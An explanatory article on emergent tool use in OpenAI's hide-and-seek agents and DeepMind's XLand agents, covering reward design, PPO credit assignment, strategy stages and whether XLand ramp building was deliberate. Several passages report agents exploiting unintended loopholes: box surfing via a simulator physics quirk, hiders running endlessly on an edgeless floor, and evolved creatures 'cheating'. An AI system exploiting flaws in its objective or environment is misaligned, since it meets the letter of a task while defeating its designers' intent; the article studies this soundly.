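# Emergent tool use, experimentation and cooperation in hide-and-seek and XLand agents

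## What were the two experiments, and what does "emergent" mean here?

Tool use is called emergent when an artificial agent learns during training to use objects for some purpose, although nobody programmed that behaviour or named it in the agent's reward. An agent here is a program that controls a character in a simulated world. Two experiments made the idea well known. In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reported that the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on XLand, a vast collection of generated games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described an agent that built a makeshift ramp, moved objects around until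 they satisfied its goal, and became more cooperative over the course of training.

### Reward, self-play and the autocurriculum

Both teams used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. The part that acts is the policy, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes at each step and puts out a probability for each available action. One run of the game from start to finish is an episode. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

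R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. The training algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average action in the same situation, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. Nobody has to specify the right action. An action can therefore become common because of reward that arrives a hundred steps later, through a sequence of events that no designer had in mind.

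A fixed task limits what this procedure can teach. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a solitary Go player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the same board is difficult enough to have occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues called the sequence of challenges that learners generate by adapting to one another an autocurriculum. No one has to arrange tasks that lead towards something hard, as a researcher does in an ordinary curriculum, because each learner's improvement gives the others a new problem to solve.

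The usual way to start one is self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves and so always meet an opponent of roughly their own strength. Self-play also changes how agents explore. Normally a designer has to make an agent try things that look worse than what it already does. Under self-play, the agent can keep doing what has worked best so far, and its rivals will change the conditions until that stops working. Self-play doesn't guarantee progress, however. Leibo and colleagues warned that in a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same strategies forever. If a network forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can also come back. For this reason, successful systems usually keep a large and varied stock of past opponents.

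Competition of this kind had already produced surprising behaviour in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), which bred creatures made of blocks in a simulated physical world. Sims used selection rather than reinforcement learning. He tested several hundred creatures, kept the most successful, and filled the next population with their recombined and mutated offspring. In one series of runs, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. Some shoved the opponent away, some covered the cube with their bodies, and rival lineages then evolved counters to these tactics. In some runs the lead changed many times, while in others one lineage stayed ahead throughout. Sims also kept a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

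### The rules of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's game takes place in a physics simulator, on a floor with randomly placed walls and rooms. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated) and two movable ramps. At every step an agent can move, turn, grab the closest object, and lock an object in place. It can only grab or lock objects that are near and in front of it. A grabbed object stays attached while the agent keeps the grab action on. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot move boxes or ramps that hiders have locked.

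The agents receive numerical input rather than images. It consists of the position, velocity and size of anything in clear view within a 135-degree cone in front of them, readings from 30 range sensors, and the time left before the seekers may move.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 steps (40%) are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. Baker and colleagues included it to give the hiders a chance to run away or change their surroundings. Rewards are then given by team. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. The only other term is a −10 penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents are not directly rewarded for using boxes, ramps or locks.

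Baker and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.998, so rewards keep most of their value despite the delay between preparing and scoring. Measured from the opening step, a reward on the first scoring step keeps about 83% of its value (0.998 to the power 96), and a reward on the last step keeps about 62%. What a hider does with a box while the seekers are frozen therefore greatly affects its return.

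In the reported runs, one network controls both hiders and seekers. Its input includes the agent's role, and each agent acts on its own observations and memory. As the network gets better at seeking, hiding becomes harder. This competition produced as many as six successive strategies, from simple running and chasing to locking every loose object in the arena.

### XLand

The hide-and-seek agents learned one game, but DeepMind wanted an agent that could cope with games it had never played, and built XLand as a space of games large enough to train one. A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players. A program generates the worlds, which are walled three-dimensional landscapes with floors at different heights, fixed ramps between them, and loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players take part. Each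 carries either a freeze gadget, which holds an object still for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or another player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

Goals are built from a few relations, chiefly near, on, see and hold, and their negations, applied to players, objects and coloured floors. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) gives "be near the purple cube" as a simple example. Relations can be joined by "and" to form an option, and a goal can have several options joined by "or", such as being near the purple cube or putting the yellow sphere on the red floor. Hide-and-seek can also be expressed this way, with one player trying to see the opponent and the other trying not to be seen. Each player knows its own goal but has to guess the others' goals.

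An episode runs for 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. A player's reward is 1 on each step when the state of the world satisfies its goal, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives first-person colour images, a reading of the forces involved in holding an object, and its goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the agent never observes it. While playing, the agent has to work out from the images whether it has succeeded, so if it stops rearranging objects at the right moment, it cannot be reacting to a score.

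XLand's curriculum comes only partly from competition. An algorithm proposes tasks and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The best agents from earlier generations of training also return as co-players in later ones. By DeepMind's count, each agent in the fifth and last generation had played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The researchers then tested the agent zero-shot (without further training) on probe tasks, which they wrote by hand to test particular abilities and kept out of training.

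### Three meanings of "emergent"

Both teams call their agents' behaviour emergent. The word can mean at least three things, and a behaviour may be emergent in one sense but not in another.

"Emergent" can mean that nobody programmed the behaviour. This is a weak criterion, since every learned skill meets it. No one at OpenAI wrote a rule for chasing, but an agent that earns a point for each step with a hider in view will learn to chase, and few people would find that remarkable.

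More demandingly, it can mean that the reward does not name the behaviour. A bonus for touching a box would be an explicit reward for handling boxes, and hide-and-seek has no such bonus. This is the sense on which Baker and colleagues chiefly rely. Earlier systems, real robots among them, had also learned to use tools, but their designers had given them explicit incentives to do so. A fort is different, because the hide-and-seek reward concerns only who can see whom. (Forts do bring in reward indirectly, by blocking the view, so "unrewarded" may be too strong a word for them.)

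"Emergent" can also mean that the designers did not expect the behaviour. OpenAI wrote of some of the hide-and-seek strategies that "we did not know our environment supported" them. The researchers had originally thought that the hiders' defence against ramps was the last stage of the contest, but they then found seekers standing on top of boxes and riding them to the hiders' shelter. Fort building is a less clear case, because the designers supplied boxes, a way to lock them and a period for changing the surroundings, so they very likely knew that barricades were possible.

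Some definitions of emergence include surprise. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions. A designer specifies a system through local interactions between its parts; an observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in different terms; and the observer cannot readily see how the interactions produce that behaviour. They acknowledged that the result depends on the observer. Simulated flocks of birds that follow three steering rules passed the test when they first appeared in 1987, but by the late 1990s the technique was widely used in computer graphics, and one could argue that the flocks no longer passed. Ronald and colleagues also said that a robot that follows walls by combining two simpler behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, was not emergent, since anyone who knows about the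 two can predict the result. The AI researcher Luc Steels had called the same robot emergent because describing what it does requires a concept, equal distance from the wall, that neither of the simpler behaviours uses.

Surprise also comes in degrees. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) distinguished conventional engineering, which tolerates no surprise, from the use of evolution or neural networks, where engineers expect some surprise within limits. They set both apart from cases that surprise everyone. They imagined a robot that evolves to clear litter from office floors. Its behavior is unprogrammed and somewhat surprising, and its designer cannot fully explain how it works, but it does exactly what the designer asked for. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the reward did not specify building barricades, though a thoughtful designer might have predicted them.

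"Emergent behaviour" is most useful as a name for behaviour that training produced although no one programmed it or specified it in the reward. Whether the designers expected the behaviour is a separate question to settle case by case, since a fort keeps seekers out whether or not anyone foresaw it. The question still matters because unpredicted behaviours are the most worrying ones for anyone who wants to know beforehand what a trained system will be able to do.

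In the XLand work, Stooke and colleagues use "emergent" for behaviours they saw on probe tasks, which the agent had never trained on. Success on an unfamiliar task is evidence that a habit carries over to new situations, but the habit may still have earned plenty of reward in training.

### Tool use and the four claims

Tool use here means moving or holding an object to reach a goal that would otherwise be harder or impossible to reach. Locking or freezing an object counts as holding it. A hider that drags a box into a doorway is using a tool. An XLand agent whose goal is to hold a purple sphere is not using a tool when it picks one up, because that achieves the goal directly. Dragging a ramp out of the seekers' reach also counts as tool use, although in everyday speech one might hesitate to call the ramp a tool.

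The difficult words in the definition are "so as to". Baker and colleagues write that their agents intentionally change their environment. DeepMind was more guarded about XLand, writing that intention is hard to pinpoint there and that the behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently. Under the definition, the behaviour must depend on what it achieves, though it need not involve anything like conscious intent. An agent that throws objects about at random and benefits once has therefore not used a tool.

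The two teams made four claims about what their agents learned:

- Agents learned to use ramps. In hide-and-seek the ramps are ready-made objects, which seekers learned to drag to a shelter and climb. XLand has no movable ramps, and there the claim is that the agent turned a loose object into one to reach a floor with no other way up.
- Hiders learned to lock things: first the boxes that formed their shelters, later the ramps and spare boxes that seekers might have used against them.
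- The XLand agent learned to experiment. Faced with a puzzle that it could not solve outright, it tried one arrangement of objects after another and stopped when it recognised that it had reached its goal.
- Agents learned to cooperate. Hiders divided the work of building and locking among themselves, and XLand agents that met copies of themselves in a game of conflicting interests chose the collaborative option more often as their training advanced.

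## How did the hide-and-seek agents come to build forts, use ramps and lock boxes?

Hide-and-seek training began with agents that moved at random. After several hundred million games, the hiders were locking ramps and spare boxes and then shutting themselves into a shelter before the seekers could move. Play went through six stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, ramp defence, box surfing and surf defence. Each stage after the first began when one team learned to counter the other team's current strategy.

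### What a fort is worth

Much of the hiders' incentive to build forts comes from the scoring rules. If the hiders shut themselves in during preparation and the fort holds for all 144 scored steps, each hider scores +144 and each seeker −144. If a seeker instead gets in and has a hider in view from the 61st scored step onwards, each hider gains 60 points for the earlier steps and loses 84 for the rest, finishing on −24, while each seeker finishes on +24.

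The same sum works for any moment of discovery. If the hiders stay hidden for k counted steps and are in view for the rest, each hider's total is

k − (144 − k) = 2k − 144

The hiders break even at k = 72, and every extra step of delay adds two points to their score. Even an imperfect fort therefore helps. A box that delays the seekers by ten steps improves the hiders' score by 20, so the training algorithm has something to reinforce long before any hider can build a sealed room. Discounting makes these numbers smaller but doesn't change their order. Measured from the first step of the episode, the discounted return is about 103 for the fort that holds and about −10 for the one that fails at the 61st counted step.

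Team scoring makes an enclosed space even more attractive, because the whole team is penalized for any step in which one hider is visible. If each of three hiders independently stays out of view 80% of the time, all three are hidden at once only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and their average reward is close to zero. Sharing a sealed room keeps all three out of view at the same time.

### How the policy learns

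OpenAI did not design a special algorithm for building or for using tools. OpenAI used the same training infrastructure and algorithms as for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl, a robot hand. The main algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy after each large batch of play. The estimate of how well an action turned out, compared with the policy's average, is the advantage, A. If p is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO adjusts the network to increase

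min( p × A, clip(p, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" holds p between 0.8 and 1.2. When an action did better than expected, raising its probability increases this quantity only until the probability is 20% above its old value. Past that point there is nothing more to gain from the same batch. The limit keeps a few lucky games from overturning a policy that mostly works.

The advantage depends on a second network, the value function, which predicts the return that an agent will collect from the current situation onwards. At each step the algorithm computes how far events departed from that prediction:

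δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here V is the prediction, and r and γ are still the reward and the discount factor. The advantage of an action is the δ of its own step plus the δs of later steps, each multiplied by γλ once for every step that separates it from the action. Baker and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so γλ is about 0.948.

A surprise that comes 96 steps after an action has a weight of about 0.6% (0.948 to the power 96) in that action's advantage, so a hider that moves a box at the start of preparation gets almost no direct credit when scoring begins. The credit has to come through the value function, which after enough games predicts a higher return for hiders behind a closed doorway than for hiders in an open room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it predicts 20 with the doorway open and 60 with it closed. The step on which a hider closes the doorway then has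 a δ of about +40, although the reward on that step is zero. Once closing doorways is common, the value function also predicts a higher return when a hider is holding a suitable box, so fetching the box gets credit too. In this way reinforcement can work backwards through a chain of actions, from the scoring phase into the preparation phase.

During training, the value function receives the full state of the game, including objects and agents that the acting agent can't see. The policy never receives this hidden information. If a seeker is about to come round a corner, the value function's estimate of future reward can already reflect that, so the hider's bad luck isn't treated as the result of a bad move.

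The policy is small, with 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It represents the arena as a collection of objects. The same small network turns every box into a vector (a list of numbers), so what the policy learns about one box applies to the rest. The policy handles ramps and other agents the same way. An attention layer, similar to those in language models, then revises each vector based on the others, using learned weights that set how much each object counts. A ramp beside a shelter, for example, calls for a different response from one at the far end of the floor. The attention layer leaves out anything the agent cannot see.

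The network then pools the vectors into one vector of fixed length, so the same policy can handle three boxes or nine. The pooled vector goes into a memory that carries information from step to step, and from there to the outputs for moving, grabbing and locking. Memory is useful because a hider that locks a ramp and turns away to fetch a box can no longer see the ramp.

Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own parameters instead of one shared network. Those agents went through all six stages too but needed more games. One possible reason is that, with a shared network, a seeker that needs to drag a ramp can use what a hider has learned about dragging boxes. Another is that a shared network learns from every agent's experience, while a separate network learns from only one agent's. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

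### From running to forts

In the first stage, the seekers learn to chase, and the hiders learn to run away and get behind walls and loose objects. Running works at first because the early seekers hardly know how to search. A hider that moves off during preparation can get out of sight, and it earns a point for each step it stays there. But the shared network keeps getting better at seeking, and a hider in the open has no lasting advantage over a pursuer, so running becomes a poor strategy.

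The pressure exists only if the hiders can't run forever. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, report that early builds of the game had a floor with no edge. Hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, so they had no reason to learn anything else. OpenAI then enclosed the play area and penalised agents for leaving it.

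After about 25 million episodes in the enclosed arena, the hiders began building forts. In the episodes that Baker and colleagues traced, hiders use the preparation phase to fetch elongated boxes, set them against walls or other boxes, and lock them there. The first forts were probably accidents. A hider still trying out its actions will sometimes drag a box and drop it in a gap, and sometimes the seekers will then take longer to find that hider. Each step of delay is worth two points, so even a short delay can make this sequence of actions more common.

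Grabbing and locking are well suited to blocking doorways. *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the software OpenAI released with the paper, adds both as game mechanics on top of the physics simulator. A grab fixes the object's distance and angle relative to the agent, so the object follows when the agent moves and swings round when the agent turns. Locking a box matters as much as placing it, because a seeker can grab an unlocked box and pull it out of the doorway, while a locked box blocks it like a wall for the rest of the episode.

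A finished fort keeps the seekers out and blocks their view, so they receive −1 on every counted step however well they chase. The boxes are too high to climb unaided, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, so better running and searching can't get the seekers over them.

### Ramps, and the defence against them

After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a ramp to the edge of the shelter, climb it and jump over the wall. As soon as one seeker sees a hider, the scoring reverses for both teams. In the worked example, a seeker that gets in after 60 counted steps raises its team's total from −144 to +24 per seeker.

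That delay is three times as long as all the earlier training, and the reward structure suggests why. A badly placed box can still help a hider, but a seeker gets little from a badly placed ramp. It has to bring the ramp to the right wall with the sloping side facing outwards, let go, walk round to the foot and climb. If it stops short of the top, it is still outside and its reward is still −1. Seekers must have got most of their early practice from imperfect forts and low obstacles that happened to have a ramp nearby, where a few lucky movements were enough. Having to discover several steps before getting any reward would also explain why box surfing took even longer to appear, though Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

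The hiders needed only about 10 million more episodes to learn to counter the ramps. During preparation, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they built, and locked them. They had already learned to drag and lock boxes, so they only had to do the same with ramps, and they would have benefited in any game where a ramp happened to be out of the seekers' reach. Quanta Magazine also shows hiders taking the ramps inside the fort with them. Both tactics stop the seekers from putting a ramp where they need it.

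Defending against ramps takes time, and the hiders still have 96 steps to deal with two ramps as well as a fort. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2019), there often wasn't time for both hiders to go after the ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other dealt with the ramps.

The defence also has a weakness when the hiders leave the ramps outside. Seekers can't move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. A locked ramp at the edge of the arena is useful to them only if there is something beside it to step onto. Seekers who find an unlocked box can move it next to the ramp.

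### Box surfing

Seekers discovered what OpenAI called box surfing after about 380 million episodes in total (Quanta Magazine's figure is almost 390 million). A seeker drags an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and gets on top of the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and moves towards the shelter, and the box slides across the floor underneath it. When the seeker reaches the wall, it is already high enough to get over.

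This wouldn't work outside a simulator. When someone stands on a crate and pulls steadily at it, the crate exerts an equal and opposite force on the person. The two forces cancel for the pair, so to travel across the room, the person has to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

The simulator moves OpenAI's agents by applying a force directly to their bodies, so they don't need to push against the ground. As OpenAI explained in a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, agents can apply this force "regardless of whether they are on the ground or not". Grabbing a box ties it to the agent's position, so the force that moves the agent also moves the box. On the floor, these two rules just let an agent walk with a box in front of it, but they also let an agent on top of a box ride it around.

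Surfing is worthwhile for seekers only against hiders who use the ramp defence. When the ramps are free to move, a seeker can take one straight to the fort, which is quicker than fetching a box, taking it to a ramp and riding it back, and each hider gains a point for every step the trip takes. Once the hiders lock the ramps at the edge, a seeker that stays outside a sound fort loses a point for every remaining step, so even a late arrival improves its score. A seeker that surfs in after 100 of the 144 counted steps ends the episode with −56 points, compared with −144 if it never gets in.

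Surfing emerged about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, a gap more than twice as long as all the training before ramp defence. The hiders didn't need a comparable discovery in that time because they were already winning, and their success kept the seekers searching. According to Quanta Magazine, a seeker on a moving box can also look over walls as it goes.

### Locking everything

In the last stage, the hiders lock the boxes they don't need before they build their shelter. A seeker then can't surf, because it has no loose box to bring to a ramp. Quanta Magazine reports that this surf defence appeared after 458 million games. The hiders were again applying an old move to new objects, but this took tens of millions of episodes to appear, compared with about 10 million for ramp defence. One likely reason is that locking the boxes takes more work, since there are only two ramps but up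 to nine boxes in an episode, and a single unlocked box may be enough for a seeker to surf.

The extra work also explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling after they had discovered surf defence. Baker and colleagues attribute the fall to teams of one or two hiders, which often don't have time to lock all the boxes. In an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has 96 steps for 11 objects, or fewer than nine steps to reach, turn towards and lock each one. It also has to use some of that time to move objects into place for a shelter. Three hiders together have about 26 steps for each object.

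An average over all team sizes can therefore fall while the defence succeeds wherever the hiders manage to carry it out. Imagine that one, two and three hiders are equally common and that all three kinds of team average +60 when surfing first appears. The seekers then become expert surfers. Teams of three learn to lock everything and rise to +100, while the smaller teams can't finish in time and fall to 0. The overall average drops from 60 to about 33, although the only new thing that the hiders have learned is useful. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them much.)

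Because one team's gain is the other's loss, the reward curve shows only which team is ahead. If both teams improve but the seekers improve faster, the hiders' reward falls. A flat curve can mean that neither team is learning or that both are learning at the same rate. Baker and colleagues therefore had to track the stages in other ways, partly by recording how agents moved and locked objects.

The dates of the stages are approximate. The intervals that Baker and colleagues give add up to about 110 million games before ramp defence, but they also report that their default model needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach it. The two figures may mark different points in the behaviour's gradual spread from a few lucky games to most of them. The default model took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. At the same pace, it would reach 458 million games in about 118 hours. This fits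 lead researcher Bowen Baker's statement to the online magazine Inverse that the agents completed their nearly 500 million games within five days.

Each stage adds to the hiders' work. Hiders that lock the spare boxes still have to deal with the ramps and build a shelter, and they still have to run if time runs out. The preparation phase never gets longer, so each new threat leaves less time to defend against the old ones. No seventh stage followed. Once a large team of hiders has locked every loose object and closed its fort, the seekers have nothing left to move. They still have a chance only in games where the hiders are too few or too slow to finish.

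## Did the XLand agents build ramps on purpose?

The seekers in hide-and-seek had ready-made ramps and tens of millions of games to learn how to use them. The XLand agent's ramp was a loose slab propped against a ledge, in a kind of world the agent had never trained in. Stooke and colleagues describe the episode in detail and present it as tool use. It is tool use only if the agent moved or held the slab because of what doing so achieved. The agent threw the slab, froze it in place and walked up it, and the evidence of purpose is much stronger for some of these actions than for others.

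### What the agent practised

XLand training adjusts the agents on several timescales. Reinforcement learning changes each agent's network every few seconds. Over hours, the system changes which tasks each agent trains on and replaces weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Over days, a new generation of agents replaces the previous one.

Each proposed task must pass a filter before an agent trains on it. The agent plays ten trial episodes of the task, and a policy that picks actions at random plays ten more. The task goes into training only if the random policy does badly, the agent beats it often enough, and the agent doesn't already score highly. As example cut-offs, Stooke and colleagues mention rejecting a task if the random policy scores at least 5 points out of 900, or if the agent scores more than 450 in any trial.

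This filter gives an agent little practice at tasks it can solve only by rare luck. If the agent solves a task one time in 50, all ten trials will fail about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power 10), and the filter will then reject the task as too hard. So even if some of the proposed worlds had required the agent to build a ramp, it would seldom have trained in them until it could already reach the top fairly often.

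Several agents train in parallel. Every 100 million steps, the system checks whether one agent does at least as well as another on every tracked measure and clearly better overall. If so, it replaces the weaker agent's network and filter settings with copies of the stronger agent's, changing some of the settings slightly at random. In the first two generations, the measure was participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets any reward. Later generations used agents' scores at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of the validation tasks, so an agent couldn't take over by excelling at a few games while scoring nothing on many others. This selection should favour clumsy habits that occasionally save an episode the agent would otherwise fail.

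For its first 4 billion steps, each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Training added a penalty at each step:

penalty = (1 − r) × D

Here r is the reward on the previous step, either 0 or 1, and D measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from the older agent's. The penalty disappears whenever the agent has just been in a rewarding state. A new agent therefore copied what its predecessor did while still looking for a solution, and was free to differ once it had found one. If an early agent had a habit of throwing things about when stuck, its successors could inherit it. (The first two generations also trained on self reward-play, which pays an agent for changing whether its goal is satisfied, in either direction.)

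None of this rewards the agents for building ramps, and the program that generates the worlds seems to make building them unnecessary. It fits floor tiles and fixed ramps together so that they connect, takes the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area, and puts the objects there. According to Stooke and colleagues, a training episode therefore cannot begin with the target on a floor the agent cannot reach.

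That rule covers only the start of an episode. During play, an agent could lean a slab against a ledge to avoid a long walk to the nearest fixed ramp, or a thrown object could land somewhere awkward to reach. Stooke and colleagues don't report how often such things happened. The agent had never trained on this problem, but it may well have earned reward by climbing on objects before.

### Ten seconds at the foot of a ledge

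In the ramp episode, the agent's goal is to be near a purple pyramid, which in XLand means within one metre of it. The pyramid is on an upper floor, and no ramp leads there. The agent first moves around the block that supports the upper floor, as if looking for a way up, and then starts throwing objects around.

About five seconds in, a slab the agent has thrown comes to rest partly propped on the upper floor. The agent freezes the slab with its gadget. A moment later it sees the pyramid, with the frozen slab sloping up towards it, and its value estimate (the network's prediction of future reward) rises steeply. The agent walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid. It has to be quick, because the freeze lasts only five seconds.

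Stooke and colleagues suggest two explanations for the throwing. The agent may be looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have a general habit of disturbing the scene when it doesn't know what to do. In either case, it doesn't throw the slab in order to make a ramp. The habit would still be useful, since each throw rearranges the objects and one of the new arrangements may offer a way up. In an online discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one commenter pointed out that moving things at random sounds simple, but learning when to do it is fairly hard for an agent like this.

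Freezing the slab looks more deliberate, because the agent did it when the slab was in a useful position. The use of a slab also supports the case for tool use, because XLand's goals can involve cubes, spheres and pyramids but never slabs. An agent therefore can't satisfy a goal just by holding a slab or putting it somewhere. If training taught the agent to handle slabs, it must have been because of how slabs affect something else.

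The timing of the value estimate counts somewhat against a deliberate freeze. XLand training used a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent expects to reach its goal in k steps and stay there, its predicted return is roughly

100 × 0.99ᵏ

because an endless run of rewards, each worth 0.99 times the one before, adds up to 100. XLand runs at 7.5 steps per second. A pyramid three seconds away is therefore worth about 80, while a pyramid a minute away is worth about 1. An agent that recognised a ramp as soon as the slab landed should have raised its estimate then, before freezing anything. In the published account, the estimate rises after the freeze, once the pyramid is in view.

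This isn't conclusive. The events are only moments apart, and the network produces its actions and its value estimate separately. It could therefore have learned to freeze a leaning slab without yet predicting much reward from it. But it could also have a habit of freezing things it has just thrown, which would be useful in a world where spheres roll away.

There is less doubt about the climb, because the agent constantly walked up slopes towards visible targets in training. The jump in its value estimate is consistent with a network that has learned what usually follows such a view. The network need not represent the slab as a ramp it has made. A habit of scattering objects, a tendency to freeze them and an ability to walk up slopes could produce the whole episode without any plan.

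The training method makes this explanation plausible. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the algorithm has no component that directly predicts what will happen next. It mostly learns which actions suit which situations, and a policy trained this way can seem to anticipate events when it has only been trained on many similar ones. Still, a network with memory might learn some form of prediction, so the lack of a built-in planner doesn't rule out planning.

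DeepMind also published several clips of the same agents reaching the purple pyramid in different ways in this probe task. These make a one-off accident less likely and fit the company's remark that such behaviours occur consistently. The clips don't show how many times the agents failed to get up the ledge.

### Changing course for a yellow sphere

A second episode gives better evidence that what the agent expects to gain affects what it does. The agent can earn reward in any of three ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At the start, it can see the pyramid and the orange floor, but the sphere is behind the agent. It picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor.

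About two and a half seconds in, the agent sees the sphere. Its value estimate for the sphere option jumps, and it takes the pyramid to the sphere instead of to the floor. It then keeps both objects in view.

The designers built much of this flexibility into the network. A part called the goal-attention module estimates how much reward the agent would collect if it pursued each option alone until the end of the episode. It also makes an estimate for the whole goal. A goal with several options should never be worth less than its best option, since the agent could simply pursue that one:

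V(whole goal) ≥ the largest of V(option 1), V(option 2), V(option 3)

If the network estimates a higher value for one option than for the whole goal, the module shifts the agent's internal state towards the state it would have if that option were its only goal. Training encourages the estimates to satisfy the inequality, which they did about 90% of the time on goals with more than one option. Stooke and colleagues list option switching among the agent's emergent behaviours, and nobody programmed this particular switch. But the designers gave the agent a mechanism for comparing options and nothing similar for building ramps.

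One episode can't show that the change in the estimate caused the change in direction, because seeing the sphere could have caused both. A larger test shows more clearly that the agent's behaviour depends on its current goal. On 500 simple tasks, the researchers let the agent pursue one goal for a while and then gave it a different one without restarting the episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed.

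The agent can revise what it is doing when a better opportunity appears or its goal changes. Building a ramp on purpose is harder, because the agent must act on an opportunity that doesn't exist yet. The goal in the ramp episode also had only one option, so the goal-attention module had no alternatives to compare. The agent may have been quick to use the ramp once it had one, without having set out to make it.

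### Chasms and upper storeys

Some of the agent's failures are consistent with this. In one kind of probe task, the agent has to bridge a chasm with an object to reach the target, but it falls in and can't get out. The training worlds had no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent behaves as if it cannot get trapped. Trying things until something works also helps much less when one wrong step ends the attempt.

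The agent also fails when it has to build several ramps to climb several floors. Suppose that scattering objects produces a usable ramp 30% of the time on each floor. The agent would get up two floors 9% of the time and three floors less than 3% of the time. The real odds would probably be worse, since the objects it needs may be on the floor below and time is running out. But a real skill that works 30% of the time would fail just as often, so these failures show that ramp building is unreliable but not whether it is deliberate.

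Another failure raises a doubt about simple navigation. The agent never scored in a task called Find Cube With Teaser, where it can see a cube but can't go straight to it. A tendency to head directly for visible targets, which would also take the agent into a chasm, could be at most part of the explanation, because the agent did obtain reward in a similar task where the target was a floor.

The agent could learn some tasks that it had failed without practice. The researchers gave it about 30 minutes of further training on individual probe tasks, and its reward rose by 340% on average. It learned to lead another player to a chosen floor, which it had never managed before.

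### Did the agent solve the climbing task?

Stooke and colleagues list all 42 of their hand-written tasks and mark whether the agent ever obtained any reward in each. It did so in 36 of them. The marks for the three tool-use tasks are hard to square with the rest of the evidence:

| Task | What the agent must do | Any reward, according to the list? | What the text and clips show |
|---|---|---|---|
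| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a target on a higher floor | No | Successful climbs |
| Tool Use Gap 1 | Reach an object despite a gap in the floor | Yes | Failure at gap tasks |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | The same, with a bigger gap | No | Failure at gap tasks |

*Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a LessWrong post from the time, asked how the agents could reach a higher floor in several videos yet earn no reward in the climbing task. It also pointed to a chart in DeepMind's announcement that appeared to show some reward for a task labelled "Tool use", and asked whether the list contained a typo.

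The marks for Climb 1 and Gap 1, which are in neighbouring rows, may have been swapped. That would explain the discrepancy, because the agent would then have succeeded at climbing and failed at both gaps, as the text and clips suggest.

The marks could also be right if Climb 1 is one of the tasks that require several ramps. Gap 1 might then have a gap small enough to cross or climb out of, and Gap 2 might have the inescapable chasm that Stooke and colleagues describe. None of the other tasks on the list seems to involve several ramps, which supports this explanation. But the description of Climb 1 mentions only one higher floor, and this explanation would mean that the task in the ramp episode is missing from a list that is supposed to be complete. Alternatively, the researchers may have filled in the list using a different copy of the agent, or different episodes, from those in the clips.

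A swap is the simplest explanation, but neither the paper nor the announcement confirms it. The clips show that the agent could climb to the pyramid at least sometimes. The mark in the list can't be used as further evidence of that, and even a correct mark would be weak evidence of skill, because one rewarded step in one episode is enough for a "yes".

### Which success rates would settle it?

The obvious measure is the share of episodes in which the agent gets up the ledge, across many worlds with the objects in different places. With 100 episodes and a success rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell an occasional fluke from something the agent does regularly.

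A high success rate still wouldn't show that the agent was trying to build a ramp. An episode lasts two minutes, long enough for 40 throws at one every three seconds. If each throw has a 3% chance of leaving a slab in a usable position, at least one of the 40 will do so about 70% of the time (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). An agent with no idea how to build a ramp could succeed in most episodes, as long as it kept throwing and recognised a way up when it saw one.

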